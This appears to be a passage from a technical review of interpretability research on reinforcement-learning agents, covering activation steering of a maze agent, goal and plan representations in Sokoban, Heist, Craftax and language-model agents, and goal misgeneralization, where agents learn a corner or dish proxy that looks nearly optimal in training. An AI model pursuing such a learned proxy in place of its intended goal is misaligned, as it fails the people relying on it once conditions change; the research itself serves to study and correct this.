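Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze had an open path to the extreme corner of the grid. Turner used this to make the top-right vector, by subtracting a maze's activations from those for a copy with such a path. The mouse was at the start in both, and the cheese stayed where it was. (The formula in the main text of the paper by Mini and colleagues has the subtraction the other way round, but its appendix agrees with Turner's description.)

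In some mazes, the unedited mouse settles in a dead end well below the top-right corner. Adding the top-right vector sent it all the way up to the corner. Subtracting the vector did not have the opposite effect, and Turner wrote that he wished he knew why.

In one maze, adding half the vector had a small effect and adding the full vector had a large one, but adding five times the vector had little further effect. At twenty times, the mouse became much more likely to go down or left everywhere. In at least some mazes, adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once.

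Mini and colleagues hypothesise that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the top right, which the vector increases. But if the vector did only that, subtracting it should lower the priority. A simpler possibility is that the vector represents the difference between the two pictures, which is a corridor at a certain place. This would explain both asymmetries in the same way.

| Edit | What it would signal | Observed effect |
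| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract the cheese vector | The cheese in the maze is gone | Mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | There is cheese where there already is some | Almost none |
| Add the top-right vector | There is a corridor where there is none | Mouse goes to the corner more often |
| Subtract the top-right vector | There is no corridor where there is none | Almost none |

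One of Turner's transfer tests fits this explanation. Top-right vectors often work in other mazes, but when he added one from a small maze in a much larger one, the mouse headed for the middle of the larger maze. The top-right corner of a small maze is near the middle of the picture, so the vector seems to have encoded a position in the picture. If it had raised a general desire for the top-right corner, the mouse would have gone to that corner of the larger maze.

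The explanation remains a guess, but it would be easy to test. Adding the cheese vector in a maze without cheese should attract the mouse to the empty spot, even after it has left the start. Subtracting the top-right vector in a maze that has the extra corridor should make the corner less attractive.

### Does channel 55 hold a belief or a desire?

The team first described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter on their forum post asked why they didn't say it simply encodes the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. When someone moves the cheese, a competent mouse should update that belief, but it has no reason to want the cheese any more or less. A channel that tracks the cheese's location therefore looks like a belief.

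The team gave two replies. The first was that different cheese channels seem to start different computations, each of which makes the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, while channel 42 seems to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. If so, the channels trigger several cheese-seeking tendencies as well as recording a position.

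The second reply was that the team used "motivation" as shorthand for whatever part of the network's computation attracts the mouse to a target that tracks the cheese when cheese is present. Any such computation must be made of simpler operations that are not themselves motivations, and one of these will be representing where the cheese is. Changing where the mouse "thinks" the cheese is would then count as retargeting its motivation.

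Given this second reply, the disagreement is partly about what "retargeting" means. If somebody convinces a thirsty person that the kitchen is upstairs, the person will go upstairs. In the team's sense, this retargets the person's motivation, although the thirst hasn't changed.

The commenter accepted that motivation has to reduce to simple operations, but thought the distinction still mattered for control. The maze mouse uses the cheese's position only to go there, so changing the position reliably changes where the mouse goes. A more capable agent might use the same information in many plans, and editing its beliefs would have no predictable effect on what it did. To control such an agent, one would want to edit its values. The team agreed that editing beliefs would not scale to more capable agents, and said they were mainly interested in how learned motivations are structured.

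The experiments so far favour the commenter's reading of channel 55. The cheese vector behaves as if it hides the cheese, which is an effect on perception. The mouse also sometimes ignores the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so whether a target is worth pursuing seems to be determined at least partly outside the edited channel. The differences between channels 42 and 55 suggest that later layers use the position in more than one way, but this is compatible with several copies of a belief feeding several drives.

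### An experiment to separate the two

Experiments on Network 5 can't show whether a channel encodes a belief about where the cheese is or a desire to go there, because the network's training gave it no reason to do anything with cheese except approach it. A better test would use an agent that sometimes has to avoid the cheese. Suppose that in mazes with blue walls the cheese earns a reward, and in mazes with red walls it carries a penalty and the reward lies elsewhere. After training, the experimenter finds a channel that tracks the cheese and activates a false position in it. If the channel encodes a belief, the mouse should approach the false position in blue mazes and avoid it in red ones. If it encodes a desire, the mouse should approach that position in both.

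The experimenter would also need the opposite edit, one that makes the mouse seek cheese in a red maze without changing the channels that track the cheese. Finding both edits in one network would be good evidence that it represents the two kinds of information separately. Finding neither might mean that the network mixes them, in which case the question of which one a channel encodes would have no clear answer.

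The mazes of Brown and Young are a simpler place to start. Each 8 by 8 maze contains a rewarded object, such as a red cross, and some environments add a distractor of another colour and shape that has no effect on reward. If a channel tracked the distractor's position and editing that channel didn't attract the agent, the channel would be encoding a position the agent had no desire to reach. An edit that made the agent seek the distractor, while both objects' positions remained correctly encoded, would have changed what the agent wanted. However, the agent might never learn to encode the distractor, since it can earn full reward without doing so.

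*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) applies similar logic to a model that predicts other agents' goals from their paths, using separate channels for each agent's beliefs and desires. The experimenters change the desire channel while holding the belief channel and the observed path fixed, then check whether the predicted goals change coherently and selectively. They also put a simulated agent in the same edited mental state and compare the goal it pursues with the model's prediction. This is a useful template, but those channels describe the observed agent. The maze network has no labelled channels for belief and desire, so a researcher would have to find them first.

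The task requires decoding an agent's goal as well as its beliefs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the experimenters told the model its goal, so only its beliefs were unknown. The maze mouse's goal and beliefs are both unknown.

### Is there an objective answer?

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard doubt that any such measurement can reveal an agent's goal objectively. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that it reveals only how well a chosen model of goals fits the system. Their main example is a mouse in a maze, though they don't discuss network 5.

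Part of their argument is that behaviour may not show which goal an agent has, or whether it has one. Under one definition, a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising for that goal. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so it looks no different from a mouse that wanders at random. Even when there is cheese, the mouse might want that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and each of these goals could predict the same path.

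Looking for a goal inside the network is also difficult because there may be no single pattern to find. Two networks might implement the same goal very differently, and one network might implement it in several ways. A goal may also depend on facts outside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Nothing in its head represents cheese, but an observer could reasonably say that it is looking for cheese.

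That example applies to channel 55. Mini and colleagues call it a cheese-tracking channel because it follows the cheese, but cheese was the only object they moved around the maze. If the channel follows anything yellow, its name reflects what was in the mazes as much as what the network detects. Putting a different yellow object in the maze would help settle this.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights. With enough networks for a reliable estimate, neither type of classifier did better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

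The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Different sets of weights can compute the same function, and a generic classifier may fail to detect what they have in common. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the classifier's biases might explain the failure, although they think the reason is more fundamental. The result also doesn't rule out finding goal-related information by other means. Anyone could tell the two kinds of network apart by running them on a few well-chosen inputs. Mini and colleagues did something similar when they studied one network's activations as it ran and then changed them to see what happened.

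The conceptual argument is stronger. The activations don't determine whether to describe the target as cheese, as something yellow or as a position in the picture, which is a good reason not to treat "channel 55 encodes the mouse's goal" as something read directly from the network. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that goal measurements can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measurements in suitable settings. The retargeting result needs few of those assumptions, because anyone with the network can check, without deciding what the mouse wants, that activating a given cell makes the mouse more likely to walk to the matching place.

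## How do other trained agents encode their targets?

Mini and colleagues could often send the maze mouse to a chosen place by changing a single activation, because the network's cheese channels share the layout of the maze. A convolutional network that receives the whole maze as one image naturally develops such channels, but other agents might encode their targets in a form that is harder to find or edit. Researchers have examined the internal activations of four other agents: two convolutional networks that play puzzle games, a transformer that plays a survival game, and a language model that receives its mazes as text. Both convolutional networks had map-like codes, and editing these codes changed where the agent went. Small edits to the activations had no such effect in the other two agents.

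### A plan laid out on the board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player must push boxes onto target squares and can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that receives the whole 10 by 10 board as an image with one pixel per square. Unlike the maze network, it has a memory. Each of its three main layers carries 32 channels over from one step to the next, and the network updates them all three times before every move.

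Each channel is a grid the size of the board, although its contents may be shifted by a square or two. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that 59, which they call path channels, encode planned movements. For example, one channel is active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two, the "down" channels are active at the first two squares of the route and the "right" channels at the next two. Eight other channels mostly mark the targets.

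Both parts of this code are allocentric. The active cell stands for a square on the board, and "right" means right on the board wherever the agent is. The cheese channels in the maze network encode only an object's position, whereas path channels also encode the route to it.

The network builds a route from both ends. It first activates path channels next to the boxes and the targets, then extends these fragments through small grids of weights that Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels. For a "right" channel, the process in simplified form is

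$$p(x,y) \leftarrow g\bigl(a\,p(x-1,y) + b\,p(x+1,y) + c(x,y)\bigr),$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the channel's activation at a square, $a$ and $b$ are positive weights, $g$ keeps the result within bounds, and $c$ is a signal from the board. The first term extends a route forward from a box: after a push to the right from $(x-1,y)$, the box is at $(x,y)$ and can be pushed right again. The second term extends a route backward from a target. At walls $c$ is negative, and the same kernels carry the negative values back along a blocked route until it disappears and another can take its place. Other kernels handle turns, and where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

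Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already seen signs of this two-way search in another agent with the same architecture. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to predict whether the agent would step onto each square or push a box off it, and in which direction. A probe that read only the activations for that square did almost as well as one that also read those for the eight neighbouring squares, so the agent stores its plan square by square. Probes that read the raw board instead did much worse, so the probes probably weren't working out the plan themselves.

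The plans also improved as the network kept computing. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate over those steps.

### Changing the route

To test whether the network relies on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues set these channels' previous values to zero and recomputed them from the previous observation alone, so that the channels couldn't store a plan over several steps. This reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because doing this to 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

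Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to try to change the agent's next action. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, but editing the channels for the agent's own path worked in only 53.2%. They attribute the lower rate to the path channels having no effect while the agent is pushing a box.

Bush and colleagues tested whether such edits could change a whole route. They built levels with a short route and a long one. Using the directions their probes had learned, they marked the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. With the edit in the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases when the routes were for the agent itself, and in 80.6% when they were for a box. Random edits of similar size had success rates of 27.8% and 4.1%. Each level appeared in eight rotated and reflected versions, so a preference for one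 side of the screen can't explain the result.

In these experiments, the edits changed the agent's route, but it still put the boxes on the targets. A closer equivalent of the cheese edit would be to activate the target-marking channels at an empty square and see whether the network plans to push a box there.

In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues found a proxy inside the planner. The agent lost 0.1 points per step during training, which favours short routes, but the path channels don't seem to record a route's length. Instead, the network keeps whichever route connects first, which is normally the shorter one because the kernels extend every route at a limited speed.

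It took an edit to the network's memory to tell whether it chooses the shortest route or the first route to connect. The researchers placed two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which had the stronger activation when it reached the target. When the researchers left the longer route three squares short instead of two, the network chose the shorter one. The network therefore uses "the first route to connect" as a proxy for "the shortest route".

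Taufeeque and colleagues describe the mismatch as benign and present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The evidence that it searches is strong, and they found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more training runs. But the tests don't show how the network would behave if its goal and the training reward favored different destinations.

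### Several targets in the same channels

The maze network had only one object to find, so some of its channels could specialise in that object. Heist, another Procgen game, has up to four objects. The player collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the matching locks, then reaches a gem. To extend the maze work, researchers trained a convolutional network on Heist. This network also sees the whole maze, but it has 5 convolutional layers instead of 15.

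The researchers put each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same T-shaped maze and recorded the network's activations as the agent approached. The first layer had channels that detected particular objects. In later layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, but at different overall levels. As the agent moved, the activations for different objects rose and fell together, with average correlations of 0.956 in the third layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

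If the overall level distinguishes the targets, changing it might change the agent's choice. The researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to any object. Without any edit, it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. An edit that contained no information about where anything was could therefore redirect the agent.

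The proposed explanation is that many channels are strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. In one fourth-layer channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. Adding a positive number everywhere would then make the activations resemble those from later in the game, so the agent would skip the blue key. This fits the switch to green, but not the switch to red. The red key comes after the green one, so selecting it should take a larger increase, but in this layer it took a decrease. In the second layer, an increase of only 0.30 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to predict which number will select which object.

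The evidence for a spatial code is stronger. When the researchers set the activations to zero in three regions of the maze, the agent went to the remaining region every time. It avoided the zeroed regions even after the researchers rearranged the objects. Editing 13 of a layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. The code therefore marks places to visit, regardless of which object is there.

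The researchers also describe the negative values as suppressing targets that the agent should leave for later. This is hard to reconcile with the result, because removing the suppression should have attracted the agent to those regions, but it repelled the agent instead. It makes more sense to read a strongly negative value as meaning that the agent still has something to do in that region, and zero as meaning that it has nothing left to do there.

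The maze network encodes its one target in dedicated channels, while the Heist network reuses the same channels for several targets. The number of targets may explain this difference, but the Heist network is also much shallower, and most of the results for it come from a single checkpoint. Training the same architecture on both games would show whether the number of targets is responsible.

### A transformer without an obvious target code

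*Searching for Goals* looked for goals in an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and craft tools, and it earns rewards for a long list of achievements. Its input is a symbolic view of the area around it, along with a stretch of its past observations. A transformer with about 5 million weights combines information from different observations directly instead of passing it between neighbouring cells.

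The study trained probes on the agent's activations to predict its next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but probes trained on the raw observation were just as accurate. In Craftax, the agent's view and inventory often make its next task obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the activations also didn't make the agent pursue different goals.

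The study concludes that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. However, its results show only that the probes found no information beyond what was already in the observation. An agent could represent a goal clearly and still produce this result if the goal followed directly from what it saw. Only one probe concerned a location, so the results also provide little evidence about the reference frame of any target representation.

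The study had more success when it copied weights from fine-tuned versions of the agent into the original. It trained these versions with new rewards, such as points for killing cows or placing stone on water, while penalising large changes to the weights, and copied only the weights that changed most. Copying 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned one on the new task. When the study copied the weights for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

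This changes what the agent pursues, but it requires training a set of weights for that particular goal. In the maze network, the same edit works for many different squares without training the network on any of them. *Searching for Goals* interprets the Craftax agent as having separate reflexes for different goals instead of a general planner that one could give a new target. The penalty on large changes probably helped keep the edits small, so their size is weak evidence that the original agent stored its goals in those weights.

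### A blurred map in a language model

The language model GPT-OSS-20B received its whole grid as text, with numbered rows and columns, but its moves often fitted an inaccurate map of that grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes to reconstruct this map from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. Each probe also received the coordinates of one square and predicted whether it held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

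A probe with one hidden layer was right about 70% of the time, compared with at most 39.1% for a linear probe. The 70% is less impressive than it sounds, because some squares are easy to classify from their coordinates alone. For example, the outer wall of a 7 by 7 grid takes up 24 of its 49 squares.

In the smallest grids, the square that the probe rated most likely to contain the goal was correct about 80% of the time, according to the study's conference poster. This fell to about 20% in 15 by 15 grids, though the best guess was still less than two steps away on average. The probe also labelled too many squares as the goal. In the largest grids, it found 87% of the true goals, but only 7% of the squares it labelled "goal" were correct, or about 12 such labels for each real goal. This imprecision may come partly from the probe's training, in which the researchers repeated the rare classes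 until "goal" was as common as "wall".

The study infers from the gap between the two probes that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. The design of the linear probe makes this doubtful. If $h$ is the model's activation and $(x,y)$ the square in question, the probe's score for "goal" is

$$z = w\cdot h + \alpha x + \beta y + b.$$

The term $w\cdot h$ is the same for every square in the grid, so changing the activation raises or lowers every square's score equally and can't move the peak. The probe would therefore fail to locate the goal even if the model encoded the goal's row and column perfectly linearly. A fairer test would train a linear probe to predict the row and column directly. Linear probes did nearly as well as the others at predicting the distance to the goal, with average errors of 3.4 and 3.2 steps before reasoning.

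After the model had reasoned about its move, decoding accuracy fell from 75% to 60% for the map and rose from 41.5% to 66.5% for the next move. The maze network shows a similar change from the position of the cheese to the direction of the next move, but between layers instead of over the course of a text.

Useless keys affected the model's choices, but perhaps not by much. With no door to unlock, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67.3% of the time, but the paper gives no figure for how often it took that route when the key was absent, so it is unclear how much the key contributed. The model reached the goal slightly less often with the key (71.4% of runs) than without it (75.5%). The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress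 in games, which would make this a bias towards a kind of object rather than a place.

Editing the map was much less effective than decoding it. The researchers took pairs of grids in which the agent or the goal was in different places and copied activations from one to the other. Copying a single layer's activations didn't change the model's move in any of 456 runs, even when they edited the text positions of the grid squares themselves. Copying every layer over the whole grid did change the move, but this is almost the same as showing the model the other grid.

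### Do topographic codes need a picture of the whole map?

Among these four agents, clear topographic codes appear only in the two convolutional networks that see the whole map.

| Agent | What it sees | How it encodes targets or plans | Effect of editing activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban network | The whole board, as a picture | Topographic, in the frame of the board | Changes the route |
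| Heist network | The whole maze, as a picture | Topographic marks on places still to visit, in channels shared between targets | Changes which target or region it visits |
| Craftax transformer | Nearby squares and past observations | No target code found; frame unknown | Didn't change the goal |
| GPT-OSS-20B | The whole grid, as text | Approximate map positions, decoded with a probe that receives coordinates | None in a single layer; changes the move across all layers |

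An agent can carry information about map positions without a topographic code, as the language model does. Probes could decode the goal's position from its activations at the end of the prompt, where no unit corresponds to a particular square. But the probes received map coordinates as an input, so their success doesn't establish that the model uses the map's frame. The model might instead store the agent's position and the displacement to the goal, from which a probe could calculate the goal's position.

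A more map-like code could exist elsewhere in the model. The researchers wrote each square of the grid as one token, the unit of text that the model processes, so the activations at those tokens also form a grid, much like a channel. The equivalent of Bush and colleagues' test would be to probe each square's token for whether the agent will step there, but the published probes used only activations from the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning.

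Even if the model has such a code, the code is likely to be incomplete. The model processes text from beginning to end, so the activations at a square can't depend on anything later in the text. If the goal is in the bottom row, the activations at the squares above it carry no information about where it is. In a convolutional network, by contrast, information can spread in every direction.

The three agents found to have a spatial code all received a complete map, as the maze network did, so we can't infer from them whether training favours allocentric codes.

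## Why does training settle on a place, and what prevents it?

An agent can only head for a place if its network can detect where things are in the picture. A convolutional network can get a good deal of information about position from the picture's borders, even though its layers apply the same detectors at every position.

### How a convolutional network can detect position

Near the edge of a picture, part of a detector hangs over the side, where there are no pixels. The usual solution is zero padding, which treats everything outside the picture as zero. Take a row of cells with an object in cell $a$, so that $x_a = 1$ and every other cell is 0, and suppose that a detector simply copies each cell's right-hand neighbour:

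$$y_t = x_{t+1}.$$

Each layer moves the object's trace one cell to the left. A trace in cell 1 disappears because there is no cell to its left. If the object started in cell $a$, its trace has disappeared after $m$ layers if $a \le m$ and survives otherwise. The largest value left in the row is then 0 for objects that started near the left edge and 1 for all others, even though every layer treats every cell alike.

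Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that training can produce detectors that use the image border to distinguish positions. They trained a network with a single 5 by 5 detector to tell whether an identical patch was at the top left or bottom right of a picture. The network kept only the largest value in the detector's output, which should discard position, yet it classified the pictures perfectly. Deeper networks could do this far from the border. ResNet-18, a medium-sized image classifier, could still locate the patch with a blank margin of 128 pixels added on every side. That margin is wider than the distance from any pixel in a standard 224 by 224 picture to its nearest edge, which is at most 112 pixels.

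Networks also learn position without being trained to. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, took networks that could classify photographs, froze their weights, and trained a small readout to predict how far across the picture each point lay. The rank correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152. A readout that received only the picture scored 0.01. The correlations were just as high on plain black pictures, so the position information didn't come from what the photographs showed. Deeper layers of VGG16 carried more of it, with a correlation of 0.10 for the first block and 0.66 for the fifth.

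Removing the padding from VGG16 cut its correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. Some of that drop could come from general disruption, because the network was trained with padding. But adding two rings of zeros to the readout, without a trained network, raised its correlation from 0.01 to 0.40, which is hard to explain unless the zeros themselves mark the border. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), a larger study, confirmed that networks encode position with zero padding and not without it, and found that position information helps on some tasks and hurts on others. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that position information can survive even a layer that averages each channel over the whole picture, because the network encodes it in the pattern across channels.

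The maze agents can also get position information from their fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each cell, and from the maze's outer walls, which mark its corners. Kayhan and van Gemert note that fully connected layers can exploit position directly. Removing the padding would therefore not stop an agent from learning a location proxy. Padding may matter least of the three in Procgen's Maze, because the border of the picture doesn't show where a small maze ends.

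### Why the place and not the object?

The network can detect both the cheese and the corner, so its ability to detect places doesn't explain why it would learn to seek a place instead of the cheese. Perhaps it learns to seek the corner because it can get there without recognising the cheese.

The difficulty of recognizing the cheese can't be the whole explanation, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues removed that difficulty and the mouse still learned to go to the corner. Their agents receive a stack of 15 by 15 grids of zeros and ones instead of a picture. One grid marks the walls, another marks the mouse, and a third has a single 1 at the cheese, which makes the cheese trivial to detect. But if the cheese is always in the top-left corner, the third grid is the same in every maze and at every step, so learning to use it doesn't improve the network's performance in training.

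A second set of mazes tests more cleanly whether training favors the more prominent cue. The cheese usually sits on a dish at a random square. The intended goal is the cheese, and going to the dish is the proxy goal. With one grid for each object, the two are equally prominent, and every training method was somewhat robust to goal misgeneralization even when few levels placed the cheese away from the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then added extra copies of the dish's grid. The copies contained no new information, but they made standard training much more likely to produce an agent that went to the dish.

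The agent's own behaviour can also create misleading correlations. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. An agent that keeps following certain trajectories may learn correlations that hold only along them, and develop habits that fail when it leaves them. For example, a mouse might start at the bottom left of a maze and have to find cheese somewhere in the upper right. Eating the cheese ends the episode. Once the mouse is good at this, it rarely walks past the cheese, so it seldom sees cheese below it and to its left. "Keep going up and right" then works nearly every time, but only because of how the mouse already behaves. A less skilled mouse in the same mazes would often overshoot and have to come back.

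Policy confounding doesn't explain the fixed-corner agents, because the designer put the cheese in the corner regardless of what the mouse did. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, separates generalizing to new trajectories in the same environment from generalizing to a changed environment, and moving the cheese changes the environment. To look for policy confounding in the maze, an experimenter would leave the cheese where it was in training and start the mouse somewhere unusual, such as on the far side of the cheese.

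### When one feature blocks another

A feature the network has already learned can also hinder it from learning others. The best evidence comes from Brown and Young, whose main analysis covers 108 maze agents. They trained 12 agents to reach a single object and 96 to reach one object and then another, with 3 million steps of training for each. They then tested every agent in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first across 100 episodes.

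The agents' preferences were consistent enough for a single score per object to summarise them:

$$P(\text{A before B}) = \sigma\bigl(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When Brown and Young fitted these scores to three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the agent's favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The scores come from an agent's other choices in the same kind of test, so this accuracy measures how coherent its preferences are, not how well its training history predicts them.

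Shape affected these preferences more than colour did. But in the gem-and-line mazes of Langosco and colleagues, agents mostly went for the matching colour, so which feature dominates evidently depends on the objects and how the game draws them. Goals from the first stage of training still attracted agents after the second. If the two training goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and the new feature less, than it otherwise would have.

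Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. The agent's value for an object is the sum of its values for the object's features, and training increases the feature values until the total for the current goal reaches a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 4, all values start at zero, and the network learns every feature equally fast. Training on a red cross gives 2 to red and 2 to cross. A red diamond then starts with a value of 2, so training adds only 2 more, which it splits equally between red and diamond.

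| Training goals | Red | Cross | Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Black cross, then red diamond | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The diamond ends up with half the value it would have had if the earlier goal had not been red. Once an agent reliably reaches its goal, training has little left to reinforce, regardless of which feature got the credit.

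The same arithmetic shows how training could favor a place over an object, although Brown and Young did not test this. They put the agent and the goal in random squares, so location never predicted the reward. Suppose "in the corner" and "cheese" are two features of one target. In their model, a feature's share of the value grows with the square of its salience, meaning how readily the network learns it. If the corner is twice as salient as the cheese, the ceiling of 4 splits into 3.2 for the corner and 0.8 for the cheese. If we then move the cheese out of the corner, the mouse would choose the cheese over the corner only about 8% of the time, since $\sigma(0.8 - 3.2) \approx 0.08$.

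It is less clear how much the order of training matters. A version of the model that ignored the order predicted preferences almost as well as the full one. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a fairly small part of the variation. They also trained each agent only once, with a single network architecture. Their results therefore only modestly support the guess that the maze networks kept an early preference for the corner.

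### Why a corner-seeker can be nearly optimal

If the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, the reward can't correct a mouse that seeks the corner instead of the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that adding a few mazes with the cheese elsewhere may not fix this, even though a mouse that ignores the cheese loses reward in those mazes.

Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the discounted reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$, when $R$ is the intended goal. The policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible policy for that level:

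$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy optimal for the proxy goal has a regret of more than $C$ on the intended goal. Suppose $C$-distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training mix, $\Lambda_{\text{train}}$, and a larger share $\beta$ of the mix the agent meets after training, $\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}$. Rewards are scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1.

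The first theorem concerns training that gets within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy goal after training and satisfies both

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon$$

and

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C.$$

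If levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy are rare enough, an agent can pursue the proxy in all of them and still look almost perfect in training.

For example, suppose 1% of training mazes have displaced cheese, and a corner-seeker stumbles on it in a fifth of those. (The fifth is an invented figure.) Ignoring discounting, its average return in training is

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.992,$$

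compared with 1 for a perfect cheese-seeker. If every maze after training has displaced cheese, its average return falls to 0.2. A fault that cost the mouse 0.8% of its reward in training now costs it 80%.

That 0.8% is also a weak signal to learn from. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran 256 mazes in parallel, so at 1% only two or three would have displaced cheese at any time.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, not that training will find it. The nearly optimal policy that the network learns depends on the biases already described. Longer training can also reduce $\varepsilon$. In the dish mazes, when one level in a thousand was distinguishing, standard training gradually stopped producing dish-seekers after 200 million steps. With rarer distinguishing levels, extending training brought diminishing returns, even at 1.5 billion steps.

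### Ten per cent for the corner, one per cent for the dish

The experiments used domain randomization as standard training, continually drawing new random levels from a fixed mix. The mazes were 13 by 13 squares, and the share of distinguishing levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In the corner mazes, the agents misgeneralized until about 10% of the levels had displaced cheese. Below that share, they still did well in ordinary mazes and reached the corner in distinguishing ones, so they were not just confused. In the dish mazes, a share of about 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization.

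Given this gap, a place seems to be a much more persistent proxy than an object. The gap is more surprising because six grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese, which should have made the dish harder to dislodge.

But the two kinds of maze also differ in what the mouse practises. In the ordinary dish mazes, the cheese and dish can be at any square, so the mouse learns to travel to a marked square wherever that square is. The cheese's grid always marks the right square, so to do well in a distinguishing maze, the mouse only has to follow that grid instead of the other six. In the ordinary corner mazes, the mouse learns to reach only one square. It then has to learn, from the few mazes with displaced cheese, both to use the cheese's grid and to find its way to arbitrary squares. Some of the agents that ignored displaced cheese may therefore have lacked the skill to reach it.

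The two proxies also differ in that touching the dish ends the episode and reaching the corner doesn't. A mouse that goes to the dish first loses any chance of the cheese, while one that goes to the corner first could still fetch the cheese and, with a discount factor of 0.999, lose little reward. But a mouse that did this would score well in the distinguishing mazes, where the misgeneralizing agents scored badly, so this difference can't explain much of the gap.

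The comparison therefore isn't good evidence that networks are biased toward places over objects. A more modest conclusion is that location proxies are hard to correct because a place is a perfect proxy for an object only if the object never moves, and in that case the agent never practises reaching the object anywhere else.

One could test this by adding mazes without cheese, in which the mouse earns a reward for reaching some other object at a random square. The mouse would then practise reaching arbitrary squares, while the cheese still rarely moved. If the 10% threshold fell to near 1%, a lack of skill would explain most of the gap. If it stayed at 10%, the corner would seem to be a harder goal to train away.

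### Why were so few displaced coins enough?

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, even though the agent's original goal of moving right did not involve coins. Two features of the game could explain why CoinRun needed changes in a much smaller share of levels than the corner maze did, but nobody has tested either.

An agent that only runs right still bumps into many displaced coins and earns a reward just after touching each one, which gives training something to reinforce. A mouse heading for the corner rarely enters the side branch where the cheese is. If it never does, it gets no reward in that maze and has no successful example to learn from.

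CoinRun's view also follows the player, so the coin appears at many positions on the screen even if it never moves within the level. In the corner maze, the cheese stays in the same cell of the input throughout training. CoinRun agents may therefore have already learned most of what they need to approach a coin, and require only a few examples of coins away from the wall to learn the rest. Training a mouse in corner mazes with a view centred on the mouse would test this. If the explanation is right, placing the cheese outside the corner in far fewer than 10% of mazes should correct the proxy.

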